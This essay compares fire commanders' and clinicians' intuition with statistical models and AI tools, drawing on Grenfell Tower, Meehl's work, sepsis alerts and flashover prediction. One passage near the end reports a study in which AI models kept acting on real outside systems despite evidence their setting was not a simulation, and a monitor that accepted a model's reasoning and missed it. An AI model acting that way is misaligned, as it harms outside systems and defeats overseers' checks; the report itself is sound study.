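Klein is known for studying experts whose intuition worked, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for cataloguing the ways intuition fails. When they tried to settle their differences, they disagreed less than they had expected, and Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide, because people feel sure whether or not these conditions hold. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under specifiable conditions.

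Much of a commander's work meets both conditions. At a fire in a plastics factory, one of the officers in Klein's study aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for it to turn whitish, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the seat of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Officers get this kind of feedback, in under a minute, at fire after fire.

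Other judgments in the same job fail the second condition. A commander who withdraws a crew rarely learns whether the person inside could have been saved. One who sends a crew in on poor odds learns the wrong lesson if the crew comes out unharmed. An officer can therefore have excellent intuition about smoke but poor intuition about when to give up a search, and the two can feel equally reliable.

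Large incidents are harder to judge because they are rare. Even if an event follows regular physical laws, a commander may face it only once in a career and so have no practice to draw on. Klein and colleagues describe one such case, a winter fire at an oil and gas pumping station that took a week to contain. Crews from six small towns faced a wall of flame over 50 feet high, with no water at the site and a wind chill of minus 40 degrees Fahrenheit. The chiefs had no pattern to match, and they spent two days trying to work out what to do. "Our heads were like stone," one of them recalled. They did compare options, often in groups, but couldn't foresee the results of any of them. The fire came under control largely because they called in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

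Deliberation was a poor substitute for experience, and the remedy was to find somebody experienced. That takes time, which commanders may have at a tank farm in open country but may not have at an occupied building. Involving more officers doesn't necessarily help either. Cardiff's researchers studied the senior multi-agency groups that run the response to major incidents and found that the groups seldom considered alternatives in simulated emergencies. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues note that commanders also get less routine practice, because British services attend fewer incidents than they used to.

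### Grenfell Tower

At 00:54 on June 14, 2017, a resident of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, called the fire brigade about a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen. British practice in such blocks is based on the assumption that walls and floors will contain a fire in the flat where it starts. If they do, everyone else is safer staying put than going down a staircase that may fill with smoke. The assumption holds for most fires in flats, and each fire that stayed in its flat gave officers another reason to believe it.

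A recent refurbishment had wrapped the tower in combustible cladding. The fire, which killed 72 people, spread through the kitchen window to the cladding at about 01:09, before firefighters had entered the kitchen, and reached the roof by 01:27. Control room staff kept telling callers to stay where they were. They began to change that advice at about 02:35, and the commander at the scene formally withdrew it at 02:47.

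The public inquiry concluded in its first report that commanders could and should have ordered an evacuation between 01:30 and 01:50, and that fewer people would probably have died if they had. An evacuation would also have been dangerous, because the only staircase already had smoke in parts of it, but the danger grew with every minute of delay. By 01:30 anyone outside could see that the fire had spread beyond the flat, so in Endsley's terms the failure came after perception. The inquiry found that the first commanders, who were experienced but fairly junior, had been unable to conceive of the building failing as a whole or of a need to evacuate it.

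The commanders at Grenfell Tower had very little to help them conceive of evacuating it. The London Fire Brigade had not trained them to recognize when a tower needed evacuating or how to organize an evacuation. It had not trained them in the dangers of combustible cladding either, although some senior officers knew of similar fires abroad. The brigade's database entry for the tower held almost nothing a commander could use, and there was no evacuation plan. During the fire, information from trapped residents' calls to the control room reached the commanders late and in fragments. National guidance already called for contingency plans in case a fire spread and staying put became untenable, but inside the brigade the stay-put policy had become what the inquiry called "an article of faith".

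The officer whose floor collapsed had also misjudged his fire, but he got his crew out in time. He had an easy action to fall back on, since every firefighter knows how to leave a house. The commanders at Grenfell had no rehearsed alternative to their first plan. To evacuate the tower, they would have had to invent an operation for hundreds of people, against doctrine, in the middle of the night. That may be why they did not change the plan even though the mismatch was so visible. Butler and colleagues call the fire "unprecedented", which was true for those commanders but not for the profession, given the fires abroad.

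### Whether a machine could learn it

Much of what these officers knew is hard to write down. Klein and colleagues describe a commander who went up to a factory roof, felt that it was spongy and ordered his men off. An inexperienced firefighter thinks every roof feels spongy, and the researchers could not put the difference into words. A rule such as "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is correct but useless, because the skill is knowing when the roof is about to collapse. The researchers found no rule in any of the interviews that a complete novice could have applied safely.

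That is a strong argument against programming a computer with a commander's rules, as engineers tried to do in the 1980s, but a much weaker one against a model that learns from examples. People can't explain how they recognize a face, yet software learned to do it from photographs without being given an explanation. Whether a model could learn to read a fire depends on the data. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are a fair place to start, which here mean that the cues must predict the outcome and that somebody must have recorded both.

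Most of the cues commanders rely on are not yet recorded. A camera can record the color of smoke, but nothing in ordinary use records how a roof feels under a boot. Researchers could use head-mounted cameras to build a library of what commanders saw and ordered, but Cohen-Hatton and colleagues erased their footage within 30 days, as their privacy safeguards required. The missing outcomes are a harder problem, because a model can't learn from a video whether a crew that came out should have stayed in. These gaps are reasons to doubt that anyone has built a model that can make these judgments, though the gaps could close.

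A model could also learn the wrong lesson as thoroughly as a person does. If it had been trained to imitate London's commanders before 2017, it would have learned to tell residents to stay put. Training it on the outcomes of tower fires around the world would have given it examples of foreign cladding fires, which the commanders lacked. But there were few such fires, and nobody can say how the model would have assessed the one at Grenfell.

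Klein and colleagues predicted that under time pressure, machine aids that offer a commander options would go unused or make performance worse, while aids that improve situation awareness would help. That seems right for an ordinary house fire, where the officer already has a workable option and needs to know whether the fire is in the basement. Grenfell is a counterexample, because the commanders could see the fire on the outside of the building but lacked the option of evacuating it.

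## What a person at the scene knows that a model does not

An experienced commander picks up cues that no instrument records, such as the give of a roof underfoot. But researchers have compared experts with formulas in other professions for seventy years, and formulas that lack such cues have mostly matched or beaten the experts who have them.

The psychologist Paul Meehl opened the subject in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same things, such as which patients would respond to treatment or which parolees would offend again. The formulas did as well as the clinicians or better in all but one. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formulas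 did as well or better in all but eight. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview. This is a problem for the argument that knowing the context gives people an advantage, since talking to someone is the obvious way to learn what the file leaves out.

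Unlike a formula, people don't always give the same fact the same weight. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of judges who gave longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost.

The record is less damaging to commanders than it looks. Many of the predictions concerned outcomes months away, so the clinicians lacked the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. Grove and Meehl were also comparing two ways of combining data already collected. A formula can weigh the color of the smoke against the age of the building only if someone has observed and entered both, so the studies are little guide to who would notice the smoke. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions partly to clinicians having more data than the formula, but clinicians also had more data in many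 of the studies where they did not outperform it.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl also gave the best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, field and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the movies tonight. If his doctor then says he has just broken his leg, we should disregard the prediction. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that a statistical model has no input for. The fact has to be rare because people would add a common one to the model.

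Such cases exist, but people see them far more often than they occur. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who could depart from a formula found too many exceptions, and that more of their corrections were wrong than right.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even to a perceptive reviewer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 predictions involve a real broken leg. The formula gets all 10 wrong and 90% of the other 990 right, for a total of 891 correct. The reviewer spots 9 of the 10 broken legs but also imagines one in 5% of the ordinary cases, or about 50. Reversing those 50 predictions introduces 45 errors and fixes 5, so even with the 9 broken legs caught, the total drops to 860. To match the formula, the reviewer could imagine a broken leg in only about 11 of the 990 ordinary cases.

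That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and at a fire they aren't. If each of the 9 real exceptions is a floor about to collapse under a crew, and each of the 50 false ones is a needless withdrawal from an empty building, most people would take the 860. If someone is trapped inside, the false alarms cost much more. (How often people's overrides turn out to be right is a later subject.)

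### A test for what the model lacks

A commander can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks. Alur and colleagues show this with a small example that can be adapted to a fire. Suppose the danger in a building is the sum of *X*, which the sensors measure, and *U*, which only the commander can observe. The model reports *X* exactly. The commander registers only whether *X* and *U* are each high or low, and is somewhat erratic. If buildings differ mostly in *X*, the model's estimates will be closer to the truth on average. But the commander's cruder estimates still contain information about *U* that no model using only *X* could supply.

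This gives "context" an exact meaning. Let *X* be everything the model receives, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's judgment. The expert adds nothing if

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

This means that, among cases with the same *X*, the expert's judgment gives no further information about the outcome. If the outcome still depends on the judgment in those cases, the expert has added information.

To test for this, Alur and colleagues pair cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so. For each pair, they swap the expert's two judgments with 50% probability. They then count the errors in the whole shuffled data set and repeat the process 1,000 times. An expert with no extra information can tell the two cases in a pair apart only by luck, so the shuffled data should contain about as many errors as the real data. If the real judgments produce fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the difference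 is probably not due to luck.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates these patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted. Guidelines allow doctors to send home patients who score 0 or 1. A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The correct decision was to admit patients who had a bad outcome and send home those who didn't.

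| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those with a bad outcome | Sent home, of those without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The checklist is more accurate than the doctors. But the doctors were evidently trying hard not to send a sick patient home, and the most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who came to harm.

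The doctors still passed the test easily. Swapping their decisions for two patients changes the number of errors only if they admitted one and discharged the other, and only one had a bad outcome. Of 1,000 pairs that matched on all nine facts, 44 met both conditions. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome.

This shows that doctors had information missing from nine particular inputs, not that triage needs a doctor. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding more dangerous, aren't part of the score and may not be in the patient's record. A doctor finds out about them by asking, but the hospital could also add the question to the checklist, and a new test with ten inputs might leave less for the doctors to contribute. The outcome measure may also make the doctors' decisions look slightly better than they were. Only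 a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure there, so admitting someone makes that kind of bad outcome more likely to be recorded. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters less here because a separate specialist decides on procedures and because readmissions reveal mistaken discharges.

Doctors can know something a model does not without improving its predictions much. In a follow-up study, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided the same patients into seven groups whose members simple decision-tree models could not tell apart. Within those groups, the doctors' decisions still tracked which patients came to harm, but adding the decisions to the predictions cut the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

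They gained more by choosing which patients the doctors should decide on. One policy left a single group of patients to the doctors and automated the other 86% of decisions. It caught 97.4% of the bad outcomes and admitted 53.6% of the patients who had none, compared with 77.0% when doctors made every decision. Guidelines call for catching at least 99%, so a hospital couldn't adopt this policy as it stands. But most of the doctors' useful information seems to have been about a minority of patients.

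### Missing facts and better readings

Sometimes the expert has no extra facts at all. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. On average they were about equally good at detecting a collapsed lung. But on 148 of the X-rays all eight algorithms reported a collapse, and the radiologists recognized that some of them were wrong. One radiologist cleared 43% of the patients in this group who had no collapse, while still catching 84% of those who did. The radiologists had the same image as the algorithms and nothing else, so they were reading it better. (The correct answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have helped them.)

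A fire department would need to know whether its commanders do better than the software because they have more information or because they use the same information better. If the software never received the crew's radio traffic, the department has to supply it. If the commanders do better with the same information, a better model could match them without new equipment. In the emergency-department test, the paired patients had identical inputs, so only additional information could distinguish them. The eight algorithms tested on the X-rays could not tell them apart, but another algorithm might have.

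Many of the facts a model lacks come from conversation. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines advisers at Georgia State University who worked with software that flags students at risk of dropping out. In 5,269 meetings, the advisers chose among 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counseling. For five kinds, the advisers' choice of who received help was related to how the students later did, even after accounting for the data an algorithm would have had. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

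Schechtman and colleagues estimate from this that two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". They cannot claim more than plausibility, because they also prove that nobody can establish this kind of expertise from observation alone. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial where the advising program had a significant benefit. Advisers at the other institutions could talk to their students too, so access to context was evidently not enough.

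### When the extra fact changes the order

A commander may know something relevant that makes no difference to what the crew should do. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) therefore argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that researchers who test for extra information are measuring the wrong thing. The information matters only if it changes the estimate enough to make a different action the better choice.

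At the burning house, that line is the ratio of *C*, the cost the service assigns to a firefighter's death, to *V*, the value it assigns to a rescue. Suppose software puts the chance of a rescue at 0.5 and the chance of losing a firefighter at 0.001, a ratio of 500. The commander looks through the door, sees the floor sagging and raises the chance of losing a firefighter to 0.03, which lowers the ratio to about 17. A service that values the two lives equally still sends the crew in. A service that sets *C* at 20 times *V* now keeps them out, so the commander's observation is useful only there, where it changes the decision.

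Shah and colleagues measure this usefulness as "boundary regret", the loss from keeping the model's choice after learning what the person knows. For the stricter service, sending the crew in would now be worth

0.5*V* − 0.03 × 20*V* = −0.1*V*

Staying out is worth zero, so the regret is 0.1*V*. They prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average regret over everything the person might report. If a look through the door reveals such a floor at one fire in 50 and changes nothing at the other 49, the look is worth *V*/500 per fire, or the value of one rescue in every 500 fires. The look is worth nothing to the service that values the lives equally.

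They then paired an X-ray model with five radiologists on five lung and heart conditions, giving 25 combinations, and varied how heavily each type of error counted. When missed disease and false alarms counted equally, a radiologist's reading tended to have more decision value on the X-rays where it improved the prediction more, in all 25 combinations. When false alarms counted five times as much, the readings had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, over 97% had none. With that weighting, a hospital that sent its most disputed X-rays for review would waste nearly all the time its radiologists spent on them.

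This suggests asking for a person's view only when the estimate is close to the decision threshold, which would suit a service with few officers to spare. The weakness is again the broken-leg problem, because the service can't know the value of a look through the door without knowing how often it reveals something decisive. A fire like the one at Blaina could have seemed far from the threshold until it exploded.

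### Giving language models the missing context

If models lack context only because they lack inputs, supplying those inputs should improve their answers. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted 1,446 items from five wildfire tasks twice, once with the question alone and once with one added piece of information. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

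| Task | Added information | Without it | With it | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tomorrow's staffing (error) | Up to six similar past fire-days, with outcomes | 0.157–0.193 | 0.170–0.248 | 0.146, repeat today's count |
| Find smoke (share found) | Earlier clear image from the same camera | 0.509–0.643 | 0.554–0.741 | 0.920, measure the change between images |
| Answer questions on aerial images (share correct) | Summary of thermal readings | 0.534–0.650 | 0.544–0.657 | 0.627, give the commonest answer |
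| Predict fire danger (average precision) | Monthly climate averages | 0.485–0.697 | 0.515–0.682 | 0.654, rank by temperature |
| Answer questions on fire records (share correct) | Search access to the database | 0.000–0.160 | 0.885–1.000 | 0.141, give one fixed answer |

Database access raised accuracy from at most 16% to at least 88% on questions about 2.3 million fire records. No model could have memorized all of those records, and the search tool fetched the answers. For a commander, the equivalent facts would be the type of floor in a building or the location of a hydrant. A person at the scene has an advantage on such facts only until the model is connected to a database that contains them.

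For staffing, an error of 0.146 means missing by about 15% of a fire's average staffing, and no core model did better than repeating today's number. Here, by contrast, the similar past fires raised the error on five of the six models, on three of them by a margin unlikely to be chance. Two models mostly copied the middle value of the examples, a rule that gives an error of 0.249. Zhao and colleagues then chose better examples by also matching recent changes in staffing and in the fire's growth. This lowered the error on all six models, but the four proprietary ones only returned to roughly their error without examples. Somebody has to judge which resemblances between fires matter, and commanders can get that wrong too, as they did at Grenfell Tower.

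The staffing result is weaker evidence about the models' judgment than it seems, because the target was the number of people agencies reported, not the number the fire needed. If an agency tends to keep its staffing steady, a prediction that repeats today's count will score well whether or not that count is right for the fire.

An earlier experiment had produced much better results for language models. In *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave them data on terrain, weather, population and fire stations for five large California fires. For each fire, one of the language models forecast daily staffing and cost with less error than a physical model and a neural network. But the most accurate language model varied from fire to fire, and a department would have to pick one in advance. The neural network had only nine other fires to learn from. Chen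 and colleagues also didn't test the rule of repeating today's count, and after AI4Fire it is hard to be impressed by a staffing forecast without that comparison.

The other tasks show how easily added context can mislead. In the smoke task, the time gap between the two images revealed the answer. Once Zhao and colleagues matched the gaps and hid the clock, the simple detector performed near chance, though the earlier image still helped the models a little. In the aerial task, the data set labeled 67 images of fires as smoldering or free of fire. Each had a maximum temperature of exactly 187.424 °C, apparently because something in the recording cut off higher values. In the fire-danger task, two models predicted fire for only 4% and 6% of items when the true share was 34%. When told the true share, they predicted 25% and 17%. A local officer would know roughly how common fires are and could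 tell the model in one sentence.

The models answered questions about past wildfires and were not tested in live command. No human experts answered the same questions. Zhao and colleagues planned to use a set of structure-fire questions but withdrew it because the questions didn't identify the images they referred to, and they found no other public set. They also gave the models no worked examples and didn't request extra reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, which might well do better on staffing or smoke. But a newer model still can't supply a fact about a building that nobody recorded.

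### Drafts written from incomplete notes

In a written risk assessment, a language model should easily list the hazards typical of a kind of site, since so much has been written about them. A draft for a car workshop can include fuel, lifts and welding gas before anyone has visited. Hazards specific to that workshop on that day, such as a blocked exit or a leaking cylinder, are harder to identify. AI4Fire doesn't measure how well a model identifies them, because its automatic scoring never checks written advice that could endanger a crew. Medicine offers a closer comparison.

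Doctors use short scores to estimate a patient's risk from their notes. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) points out that the standard benchmark for language models on this task treats anything the notes don't mention as absent or normal. But a patient whose notes don't mention coughing up blood may still be doing so, and assuming otherwise can put them in a lower-risk group. Similarly, a draft that omits gas cylinders because no one radioed about them would look the same as a draft for a building without any.

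A safe system would ask for missing information, but only when it could change the result. The HEART score for chest pain has five parts worth up to 2 points each, and a total of 0 to 3 means low risk. If four parts add up to 1, the patient is at low risk whatever the fifth is. If they add up to 3, the fifth could change the result, so the system should ask for it. According to *Unknown is not normal*, language models commit to an answer when the facts don't settle it, hold back when the facts do, and ask too few questions or too many. To find out how often the same faults would spoil a workplace assessment, an inspector could walk round the site with the model's draft and count the hazards it missed.

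More notes would help, up to a point. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) reports that adding doctors' written notes to a model improved a standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, by about 2% for deaths and 3% for readmissions. Part of such a gain may come from the doctors' own judgment, recorded in the notes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows that using what clinicians had already concluded can really improve a model's predictions, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model could have recognized the problem before they did. A model trained on radio traffic could likewise learn that a building is dangerous when a worried officer asks for a second crew. If the department then removed the officer, the model would no longer receive those requests.

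### What a sensor or a question could supply

Most of the facts that commanders used in the incidents described so far could reach a system somehow.

| What the person noticed or needed | How a system could get it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Floor type, combustible cladding | Building records | Nobody made or updated the record |
| A fire in the basement | A heat sensor or thermal camera below | No working device in the right room |
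| A tenant asleep upstairs | A question to the neighbor | The neighbor is mistaken |
| An exhausted crew | A question to the crew | They say they're fine |
| A spongy roof | A report from whoever is standing on it | A novice thinks every roof feels spongy |
| A hazard nobody has thought of | No reliable way | No one knows to look |

The obstacle for the first two rows is money and maintenance. Software and the commander both have to decide whether to believe the neighbor and the crew, though the commander may know the crew well enough to hear tiredness in a voice. The person's advantage is clearer with the roof, because the skill of reading it is so hard to put into words.

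An unforeseen hazard is the clearest example of a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account, and people have a mixed record of noticing such hazards. The officer above the basement fire sensed the danger in time, but the crew at Blaina didn't. Being at the scene gives a person a chance to notice something that isn't on any list, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Even where that chance is valuable, it supports having a person at the scene but doesn't by itself show that this person should decide. A firefighter on the roof could report that it feels wrong to a commander in the street or to a program, and neither of them can feel the roof. To keep the decision with the commander on grounds of context, a service would have to show that the commander makes better use of the report, or receives information that nobody could pass on to the program in time.

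The swap test could check part of this if it used commanders' forecasts rather than their orders. When a commander withdraws a crew and the floor then collapses, nobody dies, so the withdrawal looks needless in a count of deaths. Forecasts avoid most of this problem because a prediction has little effect on whether the floor collapses. Commanders could state on arrival whether they expect a collapse within ten minutes, while software recorded its own inputs. Researchers could later pair fires with matching inputs and swap the forecasts. They would need a great many fires. Only 44 of the hospitals' 1,000 matched pairs of patients could change the result, and bad outcomes there were far more common than floor collapses.

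## Revising an assessment as conditions change

Even if the software received every relevant fact about a burning house, its estimate would describe only one moment. An assessment that was right given the available information can still go wrong in four ways. The data can get old. Conditions can move outside the range that the model's builders had data for, which researchers call distribution shift. The response can change the risk, as when a crew opens a door and lets air reach the fire. Finally, the description of the situation may have been false from the start.

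Faster updates fix only the problem of old data. Suppose the chance that a floor collapses under a crew doubles every five minutes. An officer who reads a ten-minute-old score sees a quarter of the true risk, and that can reverse the decision. The stricter service in the earlier example sends a crew in only if the chance of a rescue is more than 20 times the chance of losing a firefighter. If the chance of a rescue is 0.2 and the score puts the chance of losing a firefighter at 0.005, the ratio is 40 and the crew goes in. But the true chance of losing a firefighter is now 0.02, so the ratio is at most 10 and the crew should stay out, even if the chance of a rescue hasn't fallen.

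If software refreshed the score every minute, the true risk would never be more than about 15% above the displayed score. Even an old score would do less harm if the time it was calculated appeared beside it, provided the officer had some idea how fast the danger was growing.

### A hospital alarm that updates every 15 minutes

Hospitals have tried frequently updated risk scores on a large scale for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

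Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The chance that it would score a patient with sepsis above one without was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests of the model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, the lowest slightly worse than chance.

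Old data can't explain such results. The formula gave each predictor the same weight at every hospital, however much the patients differed. It also used antibiotics as a predictor, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

In 2022, Epic released a replacement that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old model ran silently. The new model did better than the old one at every site. In the table, the alert level at each site is set so that the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

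| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Chance of scoring a patient with sepsis above one without | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in the cases it caught | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

In the cases it caught, the software typically raised the alarm hours before the staff ordered a test or treatment for infection, which suggests that people aren't always quicker to notice a change. But even at the best site, about three-quarters of the flagged patients didn't have sepsis. The scores also don't carry over from one hospital to another. A score of 30 would set off the alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two hospitals, and if Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would miss more cases.

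The results exclude between 10% and 30% of each site's sepsis cases. Those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before the laboratory had returned a blood count, and Epic considers scores that early too variable to use. The hospital has the least information about the patients who deteriorate fastest, just as a commander has the least in the first minutes of a fire.

The alarms were live during the study, so they may have altered the outcomes the researchers were counting. If an alarm led to treatment that prevented organ damage, that alarm would count as false. The study's definition of sepsis also requires a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an alarm that prompted a doctor to order them could help to make its own prediction come true. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, which suggests that neither effect was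 large, unless the two cancelled out.

By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new model, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### Predicting flashover

Flashover is when nearly everything in a burning room ignites at once. It usually begins at around 600 °C, but most heat detectors stop working at about 150 °C. A program that relies on them therefore has to forecast the most dangerous part of a fire from early readings and from detectors in other rooms.

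Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a model called P-Flash to predict flashover. They simulated 5,041 fires in a three-bedroom, single-story house, varying the furniture that caught fire and the doors and windows that were open. According to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, P-Flash's predictions one minute ahead were right for 86% of the simulated fires. The team then tested it on recordings from 13 real fires that a safety organization had set in a house with the same layout. It did well when the fire started in an open area such as the living room, but it almost never predicted flashover when the fire started in a closed bedroom. P-Flash had current readings, but temperatures in the real fires rose nearly twice as fast as in the simulations it had learned from, which drew on furniture tests in open laboratories where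 the heat could escape.

In *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, Tam, Fu and colleagues describe a second version, built from 110,000 simulated fires. A detector in each of seven rooms reports the temperature every second until it fails, after which the model receives a zero. A neural network takes the last five minutes of all seven signals and learns how much weight to give each room. For example, when a kitchen fire knocks out the kitchen detector and the bedroom doors are shut, most of the weight goes to the dining room, living room and hallway. The network then predicts whether flashover will occur within a set time of 30 or 60 seconds. Each prediction takes less than a second, while an earlier method that simulated the physics took about five minutes on a powerful computer.

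On the same 13 real fires, the 30-second version was right at 43 of 52 test moments. It caught all 22 moments shortly before a flashover and gave false alarms at 9 of the other 30. Five of the false alarms came in fires that did flash over, so they were probably early. The other four came in two kitchen fires that never reached flashover. The 60-second version did worse on those two fires, with false alarms at 10 of 16 moments. In both fires, a wooden cabinet above floor level had caught fire in a closed house, and the fire died down for lack of oxygen. The nearby detectors had already failed, so the model received the rise in temperature but not the fall. The model had also trained only on fires that started on the floor.

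These false alarms are probably worth accepting. A firefighter crawling under the heat covers about 3 meters in 10 seconds, so a 30-second warning gives enough time to crawl about 9 meters in a house 14 meters long. But the tests don't establish how often the alarm would sound throughout an ordinary fire, and a crew that has heard several false alarms may stop crawling out when it sounds.

Firefighting changes the risk, but the model has been neither trained nor tested on fires that a crew is fighting. Tam and colleagues varied eight features of the simulated fires, including when doors opened, but water from a hose was not one of them. The model also needs a working detector in every room and retraining for each new floor plan.

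Officers might not predict flashover any better than the model does. Christopher Brown, a NIST researcher and volunteer firefighter, says that observation is the fire service's main tool and can be very deceiving. No one has tested officers on the same 13 fires, so their performance can't be compared with the model's.

FlashNet, a 2022 successor, does not need details of the building in advance. NIST reports that it was right up to 92.1% of the time with 30 seconds' warning, but the tests used simulated fires, and testing on real ones was the next step. Tam, Fang and Ding (2026), in *Machine Learning Based Forecasting for Building Fires*, still describe tools that rely on synthetic data. HEP Journals' *Hybrid AI Agent Merges Fire Forecasting and LLMs for Building Emergency Response* (2026) lists sensor failure during fires among the remaining obstacles.

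### When the original description was false

A language model can take in far more than temperatures, including reports that contradict what it was told at the start. But the wildfire staffing tests by Zhao and colleagues showed that taking in more information doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The model may also fail to act on the contradiction.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about tests in which its models' instructions described the setting as a simulation. A configuration error let the models reach real outside systems. They came across plenty of evidence of this, but tended to discount it and carry on with the task.

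The evidence wasn't especially hard to interpret. When Anthropic showed it piece by piece to separate copies of one of the models, without the work that had led up to it, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the setting was real. In reruns of the original task, stronger hints made that model more likely to mention possible harm but made little difference to what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it kept going. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward finishing the task. Its newer models still show this bias, but less of it.

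This is a weakness, but it gives people no clear advantage, since the commanders at Grenfell Tower also kept to their first description of the fire after conditions on the outside of the building no longer matched it. The result with separate copies suggests that showing the evidence to somebody with no stake in the original plan could help in both cases. This is easy with software because a second copy can start in seconds. The second copy should examine the evidence directly rather than rely on the first copy's reasoning, because one of Anthropic's monitoring programs read a model's reasoning, accepted the model's argument that the setting was simulated, and missed the problem.

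### Machines that avoid collisions

Aviation has some of the clearest cases of machines reassessing danger better than people. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft about once a second. It divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to find the time left before they meet. For example, two jets 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds. When about that much time remains, TCAS directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

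On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic controller handling them was covering two workstations alone, while technicians had part of the radar and telephone systems out of service. He noticed the danger late and told the airliner's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued commands for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS and the airliner's crew followed the controller, so both jets descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

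TCAS had current measurements of both aircraft, and the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed it. The German accident investigators found that the rules for handling conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS in such conflicts.

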